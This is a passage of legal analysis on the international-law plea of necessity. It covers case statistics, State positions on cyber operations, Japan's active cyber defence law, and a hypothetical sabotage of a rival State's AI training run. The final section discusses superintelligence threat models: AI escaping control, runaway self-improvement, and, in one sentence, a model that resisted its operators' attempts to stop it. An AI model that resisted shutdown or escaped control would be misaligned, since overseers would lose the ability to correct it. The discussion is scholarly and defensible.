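| British property in Portugal, 1832 | Diplomacy | Army supplies | Tolerated | – |
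| Caroline, 1837 | Diplomacy | British rule in Canada | Undecided | – |
| Russian sealing ban, 1893 | Diplomacy | Fur seals | Undecided | – |
| Invasion of Belgium, 1914 | Reichstag speech | Germany's security | Undecided | – |
| Forests of Rhodope, 1934 | League Council | Bulgaria's finances | Undecided; not pleaded | – |
| Société commerciale de Belgique, 1939 | Permanent Court | Greek public services | Undecided | – |
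| Corfu Channel, 1946 | ICJ | Evidence, safe passage | Undecided; not pleaded | – |
| Congo, 1960 | Security Council | Belgian citizens | Undecided | – |
| Torrey Canyon, 1967 | None | Coastline | Tolerated; not pleaded | – |
| Osirak, 1981 | Security Council | Israel's survival | Undecided; not pleaded | – |
| Rainbow Warrior, 1990 | Arbitral tribunal | Agents' health | Undecided; not pleaded | – |
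| Estai, 1995 | ICJ | Fish stocks | Undecided | – |
| Kosovo, 1999 | ICJ | Lives in Kosovo | Undecided | – |
| San Juan River road, 2015 | ICJ | Border security | Undecided; not pleaded | – |
| Northern Ireland Protocol Bill, 2022 | Diplomacy | Political stability | Undecided | – |
| Strikes on Iran, 2025 | Security Council | Israel's survival | Undecided; not pleaded | – |
| Strikes on Iran, 2026 | None | Israel's survival | Undecided; not pleaded | – |

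In the group without a ruling, other States tolerated three of the eighteen acts. The other fifteen pleas are undecided, so the rates below leave them out.

| What the count includes | Successes | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulings between States | 2 | 7 | 29% |
| Rulings between States since 1945 | 0 | 3 | 0% |
| Investors' claims | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| All rulings on the customary plea | 4 | 17 | 24% |
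| The same, plus treaty-clause awards | 5 | 19 | 26% |
| The same, plus tolerated acts | 8 | 22 | 36% |
| All rulings except the two of 1905 | 2 | 15 | 13% |
| The same, without LG&E | 1 | 14 | 7% |

Emergency defences have succeeded more than a third of the time, but the customary plea has clearly succeeded only once, in Urbaser, which is a weak precedent. The lower figure is the better guide to a plea under Article 25 alone. It excludes LG&E, which rested mainly on the treaty clause, and the two doubtful awards of 1905.

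### Other published counts

Wolters Kluwer reports that Argentina won four of the crisis cases that ICSID tribunals decided and lost 19, a success rate of 17 per cent. The other crisis claims were settled or discontinued. These figures count the outcomes of cases, which can differ from the outcomes of pleas. Argentina lost to LG&E although the tribunal accepted its plea for a 17-month period. It won Metalpar v. Argentina in 2008 without needing the plea, because the investors had not proved that the measures harmed them.

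Fortese (2011), in *State of Necessity, a three-star Michelin standard in Investment Arbitration*, lists seven rejections and two acceptances by tribunals hearing claims against Argentina, a success rate of 22 per cent. But he counts Metalpar as a rejection, although its tribunal said it would be pointless to decide the plea. He also includes the Enron and Sempra awards, which committees had already annulled, and counts Continental as an acceptance, although that tribunal accepted a different defence. Without those four, his list has four rejections and one acceptance.

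His list also shows that the success rate given for investors' claims is probably too high. Tribunals also rejected Argentina's plea in Total, Impregilo and the two arbitrations over water concessions known as Suez. Adding these four cases lowers the rate from 20 to 14 per cent.

Nobody has a full list of the pleas that States have raised. The United Nations recorded 154 instances up to January 2010 in which international courts and other bodies referred to the International Law Commission's articles, but it left out the parties' own arguments. Its count therefore misses pleas that tribunals never addressed. Other claims are never brought before a court or other body. Sloane notes, for example, that European governments suggested in 2011 that an influx of refugees might justify suspending the Schengen system of open borders.

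### What the rate can and cannot show

Pleas reach a tribunal only when somebody objects strongly enough to sue and the tribunal has jurisdiction. If a State breaks a minor obligation in an obvious disaster and its neighbours sympathise, there is usually no case and often no record. The rulings therefore probably understate how often other governments accept an emergency as an excuse, but the three tolerated acts are too few to estimate by how much. There is also an opposite bias, because a government with a hopeless plea may settle or, like the governments that bombed Iraq and Iran, choose another defence.

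The twelve investors' claims arose from only five emergencies, in Burundi, Argentina, Zimbabwe, Egypt and Bolivia, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Seven of the claims concern the Argentine crisis, and tribunals reached contradictory decisions on it, accepting the plea in two cases. The other four States lost every time.

In ten of the 39 entries, the State never pleaded necessity. Two of these are rulings in which the judges or arbitrators raised it themselves. The other eight include the Torrey Canyon incident, the best-known act that other States let pass. These incidents help test how the conditions would apply, but they cannot show that a plea works, because no State made one.

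States pleading necessity against other States have lost all three cases since 1945, but three cases are too few to prove that such a plea cannot succeed. If each plea had a one-in-four chance of success, three straight defeats would still happen about 42 per cent of the time. The record does support the conclusion that a State pleading necessity before a tribunal should expect to lose and should know which condition is likely to defeat its plea.

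### Which conditions defeat the plea

Thirteen rulings rejected the customary plea and still stand. Most gave more than one reason, so the figures overlap.

| Condition | Rulings that relied on it, of 13 |
|---|---|
| Only way | At least 10 |
| Contribution | At least 5 |
| Grave and imminent peril | At least 5 |
| Essential interest | At least 1 |
| Plea open for this obligation | At least 1 |

Pleas have failed most often on the only-way test, by a wide margin. Counting Enron and Sempra would not narrow that margin, since both awards relied on the test. Judges have a practical reason to prefer it, because they can reject a plea on this ground without deciding how serious the danger was or whose scientists or economists were right. *Necessity 20 Years On* reports that States have begun writing exceptions into their investment treaties because the plea has helped them so little. If that continues,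 future emergencies will produce more cases like Continental and fewer rulings on customary law.

The state's own contribution to the situation and the lack of a peril were grounds for rejecting the same number of pleas, but contribution matters more in practice. Argentina lost on that ground in all three of its losses in the table that still stand, and it was a main ground in EDF. Every plea that failed for lack of peril also failed the only-way test, so better proof of the danger would not have changed any of those outcomes.

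Viñuales argues that tribunals make the plea too hard by reading each condition strictly, when Article 25 is already exceptional because a State must meet all its conditions at once. For example, a State with a 70 per cent chance on each of five independent conditions would win only about 17 per cent of the time. Real conditions are not independent, since a government with a well-documented emergency will often do well on several. Still, the structure of the rule would produce a low success rate even with sympathetic judges, so the rate alone does not prove that judges have been hostile.

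He also objects to reading contribution broadly, because that could rule out the plea in civil conflicts as well as economic crises. That objection applies to the Argentine awards but not to Zimbabwe, whose government encouraged the occupations it later called an emergency.

No court or tribunal in the thirteen cases rejected a plea solely because the act seriously harmed another State's essential interests. Most of the cases were investors' claims, and an investor's home State rarely has an essential interest in a gas tariff or a farm. In the Danube case, where the other State had far more to lose, the ICJ rejected Hungary's plea on other grounds. The record therefore gives very little guidance on how judges would weigh one State's emergency against grave damage to another.

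## What governments say about necessity and cyber operations

None of the pleas in the record concerned a cyber operation, but since 2019 at least eight governments have published the view that a State can plead necessity in cyberspace. A Japanese law that came into force in October 2026 lets the police and the armed forces disable hostile servers, including servers in other countries.

### Why the plea appeals to victims of cyberattacks

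Suppose attackers have planted malware in State A's power grid and control it through a server in State B. Nobody knows who they are, and B's government has done nothing wrong. A wants to break into the server and delete the attackers' software, but entering a computer in B without permission may violate B's sovereignty, its exclusive authority over its territory.

State A would have trouble relying on self-defence or countermeasures, the more familiar defences. It can use self-defence only against an armed attack, which the ICJ has limited to the gravest uses of force. Governments have not agreed whether an attack that disrupts computers without damaging anything or injuring anyone can qualify. State A can take countermeasures only against a State that has already wronged it, and it cannot link the attackers to any State.

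*The Plea of Necessity* (Arimatsu and Schmitt, 2021) argues that necessity often gives a State in this position a more defensible basis for acting. The State need not show who created the danger or that anyone broke international law. It may act before the harm occurs, which the law on countermeasures does not allow, and it may act in ways that affect a State that bears no responsibility.

The plea may also help when the attacker is known. In one of their examples, a foreign State repeatedly cuts off a victim's electricity for short periods, out of malice and without causing physical damage. France would probably call this a violation of sovereignty, but some governments would not. Those governments could not take countermeasures, because in their own view the attacker had not broken international law, but they might be able to plead necessity.

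Many governments recognise a duty of "due diligence", under which a State must take feasible steps to stop seriously harmful cyber operations from its territory. If B knew about the server and ignored A's warnings, A might be able to take countermeasures against B. But B would not breach the duty if it lacked the means to act, and Israel doubts that customary law contains this duty for cyber operations.

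A state can plead necessity only to protect an essential interest, a limit the other defences don't have. Arimatsu and Schmitt compare two countries' ports. A country that imports most of its food and fuel by sea could probably call its main ports essential. A country that relies on roads might not be able to, although a shipment of vaccine passing through its port during a pandemic could still qualify. A government cannot settle the question by putting the port on its own list of critical infrastructure.

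### The Tallinn Manual

The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), a guide to international law on cyber operations, contains a rule on necessity that follows Article 25. Under this rule, the peril need not come from a cyberattack. An international group of legal experts wrote the manual, with Schmitt as general editor, and it binds no State. Schmitt also co-wrote the 2021 article, so the article's agreement with the manual is not independent support.

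The experts thought a peril was "grave" only if it threatened to destroy the interest or leave it largely unable to function. They interpreted "imminent" more loosely, and would let a State act well before the harm if the State was about to lose its last chance to prevent it.

This "last window" idea explains why a State must act now against a slow danger, like the one Hungary feared from the Danube dams, but it does not show that the harm will happen. In the experts' example, the State has reliable intelligence that a group is going to attack. Without such intelligence the argument proves little, because a government can claim that today is its last chance to stop almost any secret weapon.

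The experts disagreed on whether a State may use force under a plea of necessity. Some held that only self-defence or Security Council authorisation can justify force, and that force by definition harms another State's essential interests. Others replied that a victim might then have no remedy, for instance when it cannot identify the attacker. That is a reason States might want a wider rule, but it is not evidence that they have accepted one.

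The disagreement matters for milder operations too, because some lawyers think that permanently disabling a computer system can be a use of force even without physical damage. The experts did agree that Stuxnet, malware that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, was a use of force. Arimatsu and Schmitt attribute it to the United States and Israel.

The experts also disagreed about outside help. Most thought a State could not plead necessity if another government was willing and able to help lawfully, for example by unlocking files that malware had encrypted. A minority would have considered only the victim State's own capabilities. The majority's view is closer to the International Law Commission's commentary, which counts cooperation with other States as an alternative.

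It is also unclear whether an ally may carry out the operation for a victim State that lacks the skills. Arimatsu and Schmitt suggest that the answer depends on whether necessity makes the act lawful or only excuses the State in danger. If it only excuses that State, the ally would still be responsible for its own breach. They leave the question open because there is no clear State practice.

### What eight governments have published

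CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*, a page from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, collects the positions of eight governments. All eight accept that the plea can apply, though some do so in a single sentence.

| Government | What it accepts | What it adds or stresses |
|---|---|---|
| France, 2019 | Does not rule out the plea against a cyberattack below the level of an armed attack | Measures must remain peaceful |
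| Netherlands, 2019 | Offensive cyber operations against another State | The threat must be imminent and objectively verifiable, and the breach temporary |
| Germany, 2021 | Active counter-operations, even where self-defence and countermeasures are unavailable | The more important the interest, the less grave the peril need be |
| Japan, 2021 | The plea, on the conditions of Article 25 | Nothing |
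| Norway, 2021 | An operation against an attack that runs through a third State's infrastructure | The State may set aside only obligations of lesser weight or urgency |
| Switzerland, 2021 | The narrow exceptions in the law of State responsibility may apply | No example |
| Sweden, 2022 | The plea applies to cyber operations | It will rarely be available |
| Czech Republic, 2024 | The plea, if there is no other real possibility of dealing with the peril | The damage need not be physical |

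The Dutch government explains most clearly how serious the harm must be. It regards electricity, water and banking as essential interests, and says a State might plead necessity if almost the whole internet became inaccessible or the financial markets suffered severe shocks. Inconvenience would not be enough. It adds that a State need not determine where the damage came from. Germany agrees that a State may act before it has established the origin, but expects the State to keep investigating so that it can defend its decision.

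France's requirement that measures be peaceful is the most important limit in the table. It puts France on the side of the experts who would not let the plea excuse force. France's wording is also cautious, because it does not rule out using the plea but does not say when it would.

Germany's sliding scale is looser than Article 25, which requires both an essential interest and a grave peril. On Germany's scale, an especially important interest partly makes up for a less serious danger. This may be sensible for a nuclear power station, where even a small fault is alarming. But governments regard their own security as especially important, so the scale would weaken the gravity test in the cases where they most want to act. The other seven governments do not adopt the scale in the passages CCDCOE quotes.

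The Czech and German governments also say that a State need not have worked out the total damage before it acts. This is compatible with the ICJ's requirement that a State establish its peril, because a government can know that an attack is shutting down its hospitals without knowing how many will close. A government that does not know whether the malware it has found would do any damage has a much weaker plea of necessity.

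Two of the positions would make the plea harder to use than Article 25 does. The Dutch government says that the State must not have contributed to the situation, whereas the International Law Commission bars the plea only if the contribution was substantial. Read literally, the Dutch version could bar the plea for any government that had left one server unpatched. Norway's condition depends on which obligation matters more, a comparison closer to the Commission's commentary than to the text of Article 25.

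Governments that say nothing about necessity may think they do not need to plead it. The United Kingdom argued in 2018 that no specific rule of sovereignty applies to cyber operations, so on its view entering a foreign server may not breach international law. In December 2020 New Zealand stated that sovereignty does not forbid necessary defensive measures with minimal destructive effects. Canada and Germany also think that cyber operations with negligible effects do not violate sovereignty.

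The African Union rejected any such threshold in January 2024, and China treats unauthorised entry into its networks as a violation. A government that disabled a server in an African Union member state or in China should therefore expect to be accused of acting unlawfully, however little damage it did. The plea matters most in those cases, but Japan's is the only one of the eight governments in the table that is outside Europe. CCDCOE quotes nothing on necessity from the African Union or China, but that does not show that they oppose the plea.

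### Japan's law on disabling foreign servers

Japan went beyond publishing a position when its parliament passed two laws on "active cyber defence" in May 2025. The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats* reports that the power to neutralise hostile servers took effect on 1 October 2026. Yamaguchi's *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価* (2025), a commentary published by Japan's defence research institute, explains how the power works.

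The police may order a computer's administrator to delete malicious code, or delete it themselves, if leaving it alone could cause serious harm to life, health or property and the need is urgent. The prime minister can order the armed forces to take part when a highly organised attack from abroad threatens important systems. An independent commission must normally approve each measure beforehand or, if there is no time, review it afterwards. When the target is abroad, the authorities must also consult the foreign minister, and the commission takes the result into account.

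Japan's National Security Council expects the authorities to use the power against computers abroad, because almost all cyberattacks on Japan come from outside the country. It set this out in its operating guidelines of December 2025, *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針*.

The link to necessity comes mainly from advice Japan's government received while preparing the law. In November 2024 its expert panel considered, in *サイバー安全保障分野での対応能力の向上に向けた提言*, how to justify an operation that violated another State's sovereignty. The panel thought necessity would be easier to invoke in practice than countermeasures, because Japan would not have to prove an earlier breach by the other State. It added that some operations might breach no rule and so need no justification.

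Ministers were less specific. Masaaki Taira, the minister for cyber security, told a parliamentary committee in March 2025 that international law permits such measures "in certain circumstances". He did not mention necessity in that answer, which Yamaguchi quotes. Japan accepted the plea in principle in 2021 and its advisers recommended it, but the conditions for using the power come from Japan's own law on policing. Japan could defend an operation abroad by arguing that it broke no international law, that it was a countermeasure, or that necessity justified it.

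The domestic conditions do not match Article 25. A threat of serious harm to one company's property might be enough for the police to act, but it would rarely endanger an essential interest of Japan. Keeping operations within international law therefore depends largely on the consultation with the foreign minister.

The panel was right that necessity avoids the problem of attribution, but Japan would still have to pass the only-way test, which most rejected pleas have failed. Japanese authorities can ask a server's administrator to shut it down, which the panel noted they already do. They can also block the malicious traffic, install security patches or start legal proceedings. Yamaguchi advises them to prepare a graded response plan, so that by the time they enter a foreign server they can show which lawful steps they tried or why those steps would have failed.

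That is good advice, and the test is easier to pass when an attack is fast. Asking a foreign ministry to act is not a realistic alternative if malware is about to shut down a hospital network within minutes, but it probably is realistic if the authorities have watched the server involved for six months.

Japan may also have trouble proving that the peril is imminent. A government official told parliament that malware on an infected device could create an urgent need even before it acted, if it was in regular contact with the attackers' server and they could strike at any time. Yamaguchi thinks this could satisfy the plea. He contrasts it with a case in which a State finds malware in critical infrastructure but does not know what would trigger it or what damage it would do. The lawyer Kazuhiko Nakamura considers the danger in that case too uncertain.

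The distinction is useful, but Yamaguchi's conclusion is generous. Regular contact with a server shows that the attackers can act but not that they intend to, since spies often leave malware in place for years to collect information. The ICJ held in 1997 that an imminent peril must go far beyond a possibility. Japan's plea would be much stronger with evidence of a planned attack, or of earlier attacks in which the same group used the same method.

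Pressure on governments to act against cyberattacks is growing. *Japans Regierung kündigt harte Maßnahmen gegen Cyberangriffe an* (Ziegler, 2026) reported on 28 October that Japan's government wanted to disable computers from which attacks come. On 6 November, the government announced an emergency package after breaches at dozens of companies and agencies (SecurityWeek, *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks*, 2026). Leaks of customer data are serious, but they are not obviously a grave peril to an essential interest of the State, and disabling a server cannot reverse the theft of data that has already been taken.

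### Bystanders and the risk of abuse

The plea's main attraction is that it allows action affecting an innocent State, but this is also its main danger. Attackers often route their operations through computers they have hijacked or rented, and those computers may serve other people too. When the US military hacked the online accounts of the Islamic State group, the group's data was on the same servers as civilians' data, and the planners had to show they could target only the group's. Japan's panel told the government to prepare for the possibility that it might disable an unrelated server by mistake, or make a server unusable by deleting malware from it.

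Arimatsu and Schmitt read the condition about harm to others literally. They do not weigh the two States' losses against each other, and they add that a State in doubt should assume the harm would be serious. Suppose the server in State B also runs the dispatch system for B's ambulances. On their reading, State A could not shut down the server to save its own power grid, but it could delete the malware if that left the ambulance system working.

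Careful preparation can reduce the risk. In January 2024 the FBI removed malware from hijacked office and home routers that Chinese hackers had used to hide their origin. It first tested its commands on the relevant Cisco and Netgear models, and it blocked reinfection in a way that owners could reverse by restarting the router. But the FBI had a court warrant and selected only routers in the United States, so it did not need an excuse under international law.

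Critics also worry that necessity depends too much on the judgement of the State that pleads it. The Japanese lawyer Atsuko Kanehara makes this point about the plea in general. Secrecy makes the problem worse in cyberspace, because the State that enters a foreign server may hold all the evidence about the attack and be unwilling to publish it. The owner of the server may not know that anyone entered.

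Henning Lahmann, whose 2023 article on cyber emergencies Yamaguchi cites, warns that hindsight can distort the only-way test. He would ask what the State could reasonably have known when it acted. This is fair to a government that had minutes to decide, but it makes records from the time more important, since nobody can judge what a government knew from a summary written afterwards.

Most of these risks are manageable when an operation deletes one malicious program and leaves the machine running, but they become much greater as the operation becomes more destructive. None of the passages CCDCOE quotes from the eight governments mentions compensation for the owner of an innocent server if things go wrong.

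### Position papers and actual operations

Official statements can help to form customary law. Under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions, verbal acts can count as State practice, and public statements can be evidence of what States believe the law to be. But a position paper is weaker evidence than an operation that a government defends in public, because a paper takes little effort to issue, involves no injured State and gives nobody an urgent reason to object.

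Position papers are still better evidence of a government's view than silence. When Germany accepts that a State may act against servers in a country that did no wrong, it also accepts that others might do the same to servers in Germany, which is a concession for a country with a large internet industry. But only a small group of mostly European governments has made such concessions, and accepting the principle does not show how any of them would judge a particular operation.

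Ichida (2026) notes that the United States and the United Kingdom have disclosed offensive cyber operations abroad in situations short of armed conflict. The US military reportedly took a Russian disinformation group offline during the 2018 midterm elections, an operation that became public through press reports citing people familiar with it. A government can admit an operation without pleading necessity, which would mean conceding a breach of international law.

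Arimatsu and Schmitt, who wrote to promote the plea of necessity, cite no cyber operation that a government publicly justified by it. Nor does Yamaguchi, although he discusses foreign operations similar to those Japan plans. Examples may exist, but without a known precedent, the legal argument for the plea in cyberspace rests on general principles and hypothetical cases.

Japan could provide the first substantial precedent on necessity in cyber operations. Its expert panel told the government that operations under the new law would influence how international rules develop. Yamaguchi suggests that when Japan acts against a foreign State's agencies, it should publish its reasons, aims and legal assessment. If Japan did so and named necessity, the State where the server stood could accept or reject the plea. If Japan kept the operation secret, the server's owner might find a deleted file and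 an unexplained login, and the other State's silence would not show whether it accepted the operation as lawful.

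## Testing the plea on the sabotage of an AI project

Most of the cyber operations that governments have discussed under the plea of necessity target servers that attackers are already using. Some strategists expect States to go further and disable a rival's AI project because of what it might produce. No government is known to have pleaded necessity for that, so this section applies the tests to a hypothetical case.

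### The proposal and its critics

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known version of the idea. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a State that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, could dominate every other State, so rivals would try to sabotage its project before it succeeded. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

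*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of actions. A rival might start by spying, go on to covert sabotage and then to open cyberattacks, and in dire circumstances threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. The most important trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. The threat of sabotage is meant to persuade States to hold back and accept inspections.

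Most critics doubt that the threat would work. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves by small steps and nobody can say which step justifies an attack. A rival may also misjudge what a foreign system can do. Sabotage might fail too, since a company can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, finds the argument circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to win inspections, but without inspections a State cannot tell when to carry out the threat.

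Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that vague warnings can deter. They note that the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and that no one seems eager to test the limit. They also argue that a race to superintelligence would tempt States into sabotage whether or not anyone endorsed MAIM. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, later estimated a chance of about 25 per cent that sabotage or the threat of it will slow AI development by at least six months.

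The debate over sabotage is mostly about whether it would deter, rather than whether international law would excuse it. But several of the strategic arguments are also evidence on the legal tests, and some count against the side that makes them.

### Would sabotage need an excuse?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage is self-defence because pursuing total dominance "can be considered an act of war". Existing law gives them little support. Gary Corn and Eric Jensen, two American law professors, examined cyber sabotage of China's AI development in a book chapter, which they summarised in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*. They conclude that this development is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not respond to it in self-defence. In most cases it does not breach the rule against intervening in another State's affairs either, and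 a State can take countermeasures only in response to a breach.

Necessity is the only plea left, unless the sabotage itself breaks no rule. Corn and Jensen think it might not, since they find no rule that forbids cyber sabotage as such and believe a precise operation against a project's data could avoid both force and coercion. Their argument suits a secret operation better than MAIM. A State intervenes unlawfully when it coerces another on a matter the other may decide for itself. Hendrycks and Khoja want sabotage to "communicate rising discomfort" and make the rival change course, which sounds much like coercion.

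The answer may also depend on where the project is, since France and the African Union regard any unauthorised entry into their networks as a violation of sovereignty. Under a looser view, an intrusion breaches sovereignty only if it causes effects such as physical damage or a loss of function. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, thinks customary law is moving towards the strict view, partly because governments now want protection for their own AI systems. Kurosaki also doubts the looser view can cover spoiled training data, because the defect may stay hidden for months or years.

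Little legal writing applies Article 25 to the sabotage of AI projects. Corn and Jensen (2023), in *"Attacking" Big Data*, include necessity among the doctrines they review, but mainly conclude that a carefully designed operation might not need an excuse. Kurosaki gives the plea one clause, calling it "narrow and contested" and doubting that a hidden compromise of AI infrastructure could establish a grave and imminent peril. He is discussing a State that wants to respond to an attack on its own AI, but a State that fears a rival's unfinished model has the same difficulty, because in both cases the harm has not yet appeared.

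The three cases below assume that the sabotage breached an obligation. The facts and figures are invented.

### A spoiled training run

A company in State B is training a model that it expects to do AI research without human help. In March 2027 State A's intelligence service secretly enters the company's systems and corrupts the training. The company discovers the damage after ten weeks, restores an earlier saved version and loses about four months in all. Nobody is hurt. State A's own AI programme is roughly six months behind. The two governments opened official talks on AI the previous autumn, but have met only once and agreed only to meet again.

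The plea is open to A because the operation caused no physical damage, and neither the ban on intervention nor respect for sovereignty is on the International Law Commission's list of peremptory norms. A would also have little trouble showing an essential interest. It can argue that it was protecting its independence and, as the 2001 wording allows, that an AI beyond anyone's control would threaten every State. B will answer that A was protecting its place in the AI race. But judges have usually accepted the claimed interest and moved on to the other conditions, and A's independence is a stronger interest than most.

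The peril is much harder to establish. A's best argument is that if B's project could permanently end A's independence, even a modest chance of that is grave, and no State should have to wait for certainty that will come too late. Suppose A's analysts break the danger into three steps and estimate how likely each one is, while outside experts disagree.

| Step | A's estimate | Lowest outside estimate | Highest outside estimate |
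|---|---|---|---|
| The model sets off runaway progress by the end of 2028 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| B then gains a lead that A cannot close | 50% | 10% | 80% |
| B uses that lead to subdue A | 50% | 10% | 80% |
| All three happen | 10% | 0.1% | 51% |

A's figure of one in ten matches the chance of impact in the asteroid example, where a plea might succeed, but in that example the astronomers agreed on the calculation. Estimates of the total risk from the AI project run from one in a thousand to better than even, and A cannot prove that its own figure is right. Attaching a precise probability to a feared danger does not establish it. The State establishes the danger when people with no stake in its decision, including some on the other side, would accept roughly the same figure from the same evidence.

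The real experts are far from agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja think a State that automated AI research could leave its rivals far behind. Wildeford and Delaney reply that China has been only about six months behind the United States, that it could probably steal a leading model, and that nuclear forces could survive a rival's superintelligence. Experts also disagree about timing. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have the step from automated research to superintelligence taking months to years, but David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it could take days or weeks.

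Delaney's estimates show how easily fear can be mistaken for danger in this debate. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, but he acknowledges that China could believe this without its being true. He also notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's kind of AI will scale to superintelligence. If A's own scientists held those doubts, B's lawyers would quote them, as the ICJ quoted the Hungarian Academy of Sciences.

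Official warnings would help A only a little. Kurosaki reports that in June 2026 the cyber agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that leading AI models were transforming hacking and defence on a timeline of "months, not years". A court would probably accept that as evidence of a general danger. But A needs evidence about this company's model. If a warning about the whole field were enough, it would justify sabotaging any leading project, including A's own.

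A can still argue that March 2027 was its last chance. Hendrycks and Khoja weaken that argument by claiming that a recursion would take long enough to give rivals "plenty of time to disrupt" it, since a rival with time to disrupt a project usually has time to complain first. If Abecassis is right, the last chance does come early, but A can hardly know when it has come. MIRI similarly argues that reacting only when the automated researchers start work leaves almost no margin for error. A would therefore struggle to defend an early act as a response to an imminent danger, but if it waits, the act may not work.

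To establish the peril, A would need evidence such as company plans that set a date for handing research over to the model, test results showing that an earlier version had resisted its operators' attempts to stop it, and a B government paper on using the finished system to disarm A. Its claim of danger would then no longer rest on guesses about all three steps. On the facts given, the claim fails under the ICJ's 1997 wording, and probably under the Commission's softer wording too.

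### Did A have another way to stop the run?

A will argue that no lawful step could have worked because B's government did not control the company, the talks had produced nothing, and neither side could check the other's promises. All of that may be true, and it is the strongest part of A's argument, since A does not have to keep negotiating as the danger approaches.

But A must show what it tried. *Article XII* of the strict treaty against superintelligence proposed by If Anyone Builds It would let parties sabotage a violator's AI project as a last resort. Outside emergencies, it requires them to try other approaches first, such as trade restrictions, freezing assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A government that had signed no such treaty and skipped all of these would struggle to justify skipping steps that even people ready to authorise sabotage thought worth trying.

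A's conduct in the talks would probably decide the point, since one meeting with no result does not prove that diplomacy has failed. If A never told B which project it feared, it left an alternative unused, as the UK did with the safeguard clause in the Northern Ireland dispute. Suppose instead that A named the project and offered to halt its own equivalent under joint inspection, and that B flatly refused in January, with the training due to finish in April. A's case would then be far stronger, because B had turned down a lawful solution.

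A's lawyers would also have to deal with proposals for living with a rival's AI. RAND, an American research institute, has published a strategy called AGI Rideout, which would make a country's AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons without restricting the pace of progress. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threatened attacks. A can fairly say that resilience does not help against an opponent that can defeat every defence. But that answer depends on A's evidence that such an opponent is coming, so if its evidence of the peril is weak, its argument that sabotage was the only way is weak too.

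The sabotage delayed the project by four months. MIRI expects most sabotage only to delay a project, because developers watch training closely and can return to a saved version, and notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A delay can be worthwhile if the State has a use for it, such as finishing an inspection agreement, but A had no such plan. If a four-month delay counts as protecting A's independence, a negotiated four-month pause would have protected it equally well, and A never asked for one.

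A State that says it was protecting the world faces a further difficulty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that a regime of threatened sabotage would probably be safer than an arms race, but warns that nations could still build an AI that escapes control. Spoiling one company's training run leaves the other projects untouched, most obviously A's.

### Harm to B, and A's part in the race

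B lost money and four months, and a court might well find that this did not seriously impair an essential interest of B's. But the more convincingly A shows that the project would have made B supreme, the more serious B's loss will seem. A's best reply is that B has no protected interest in dominating others. That works if B's plans were hostile, but it is weaker if the model would mainly have designed medicines or defended B's power grid.

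Secrecy makes the harm harder to limit. If the company had not found the damage, it might have sold a defective model to hospitals and banks, and people in B would have been exposed to the defects long after A's emergency was over. An operation that hides the damage from a system's users is riskier in this respect than one that stops the system from working.

Article 25 has no special rule for a State racing to build the same technology as its rival, but A cannot plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the situation. Whether it did depends on which danger it pleads. If A pleads that any State's superintelligence might escape human control, its own programme creates the same danger, and the plea should fail. Hungary was in a similar position because it had asked for faster work on the dams.

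Whether A contributed to the danger is harder to decide if A pleads only that B may come to dominate it. A did not make B ambitious, and a State that tries to keep up with a rival is not obviously to blame for the rival's lead. But each side in a race can make the other hurry. If B's ministers had told their parliament that they were removing safety checks because of A's progress, A's programme would look like a substantial cause of the hurry A complains about. A's plea would be weaker still if A kept training its own model during the four months it gained, because it would then have used an emergency to catch up.

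The contribution test therefore favours States with little AI. Hendrycks and Khoja mention Russia as a country that might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting rivals' projects or stealing their models. Russia might also find it easier than China to say that it had not helped to start the race. This result is odd, but no odder than in other fields, where a State with no dams, for example, can complain about another State's dams.

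### Can a State plead necessity for an act it denies?

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a developer that fears sabotage will be cautious whoever carries it out. But A cannot plead necessity for entering the company's systems while it denies having entered them.

A could deny the act and plead necessity in the alternative, though the denial would weaken the plea. Belgium also pleaded necessity in the alternative over Kosovo, but it was open about the bombing and disputed only the law. If A disputes the facts, it can hardly produce its best evidence, the minutes of the meeting at which its ministers considered and rejected other options. Nor can it rely on other governments' silence as a sign that they tolerated the act, since they would not know about it.

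Article 25 sets no deadline for the plea, so A could confess later. It would then have to explain the delay, and a justification offered only after investigators have found the culprit will look invented after the fact. Lord Ashburton regretted in 1842 that Britain had not explained the Caroline raid at once, even though Britain had carried it out openly.

The least bad course for A is to tell B's government privately, soon after the operation, what it did and why. B could then repair the model, and A could show that it had treated the act as a temporary emergency measure. Few intelligence services would agree to this, because it would expose how they got in. That exposure would do A real harm, but A would still bear the full burden of proof. A court might agree to see some of the evidence in private.

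So the plea fails on the peril and only-way tests, and perhaps also on contribution. It would become arguable if A had independent proof of the danger, had offered a joint inspection and been refused, and had halted its own project. Meeting only one of these conditions would probably not be enough.

### A missile strike on a data centre

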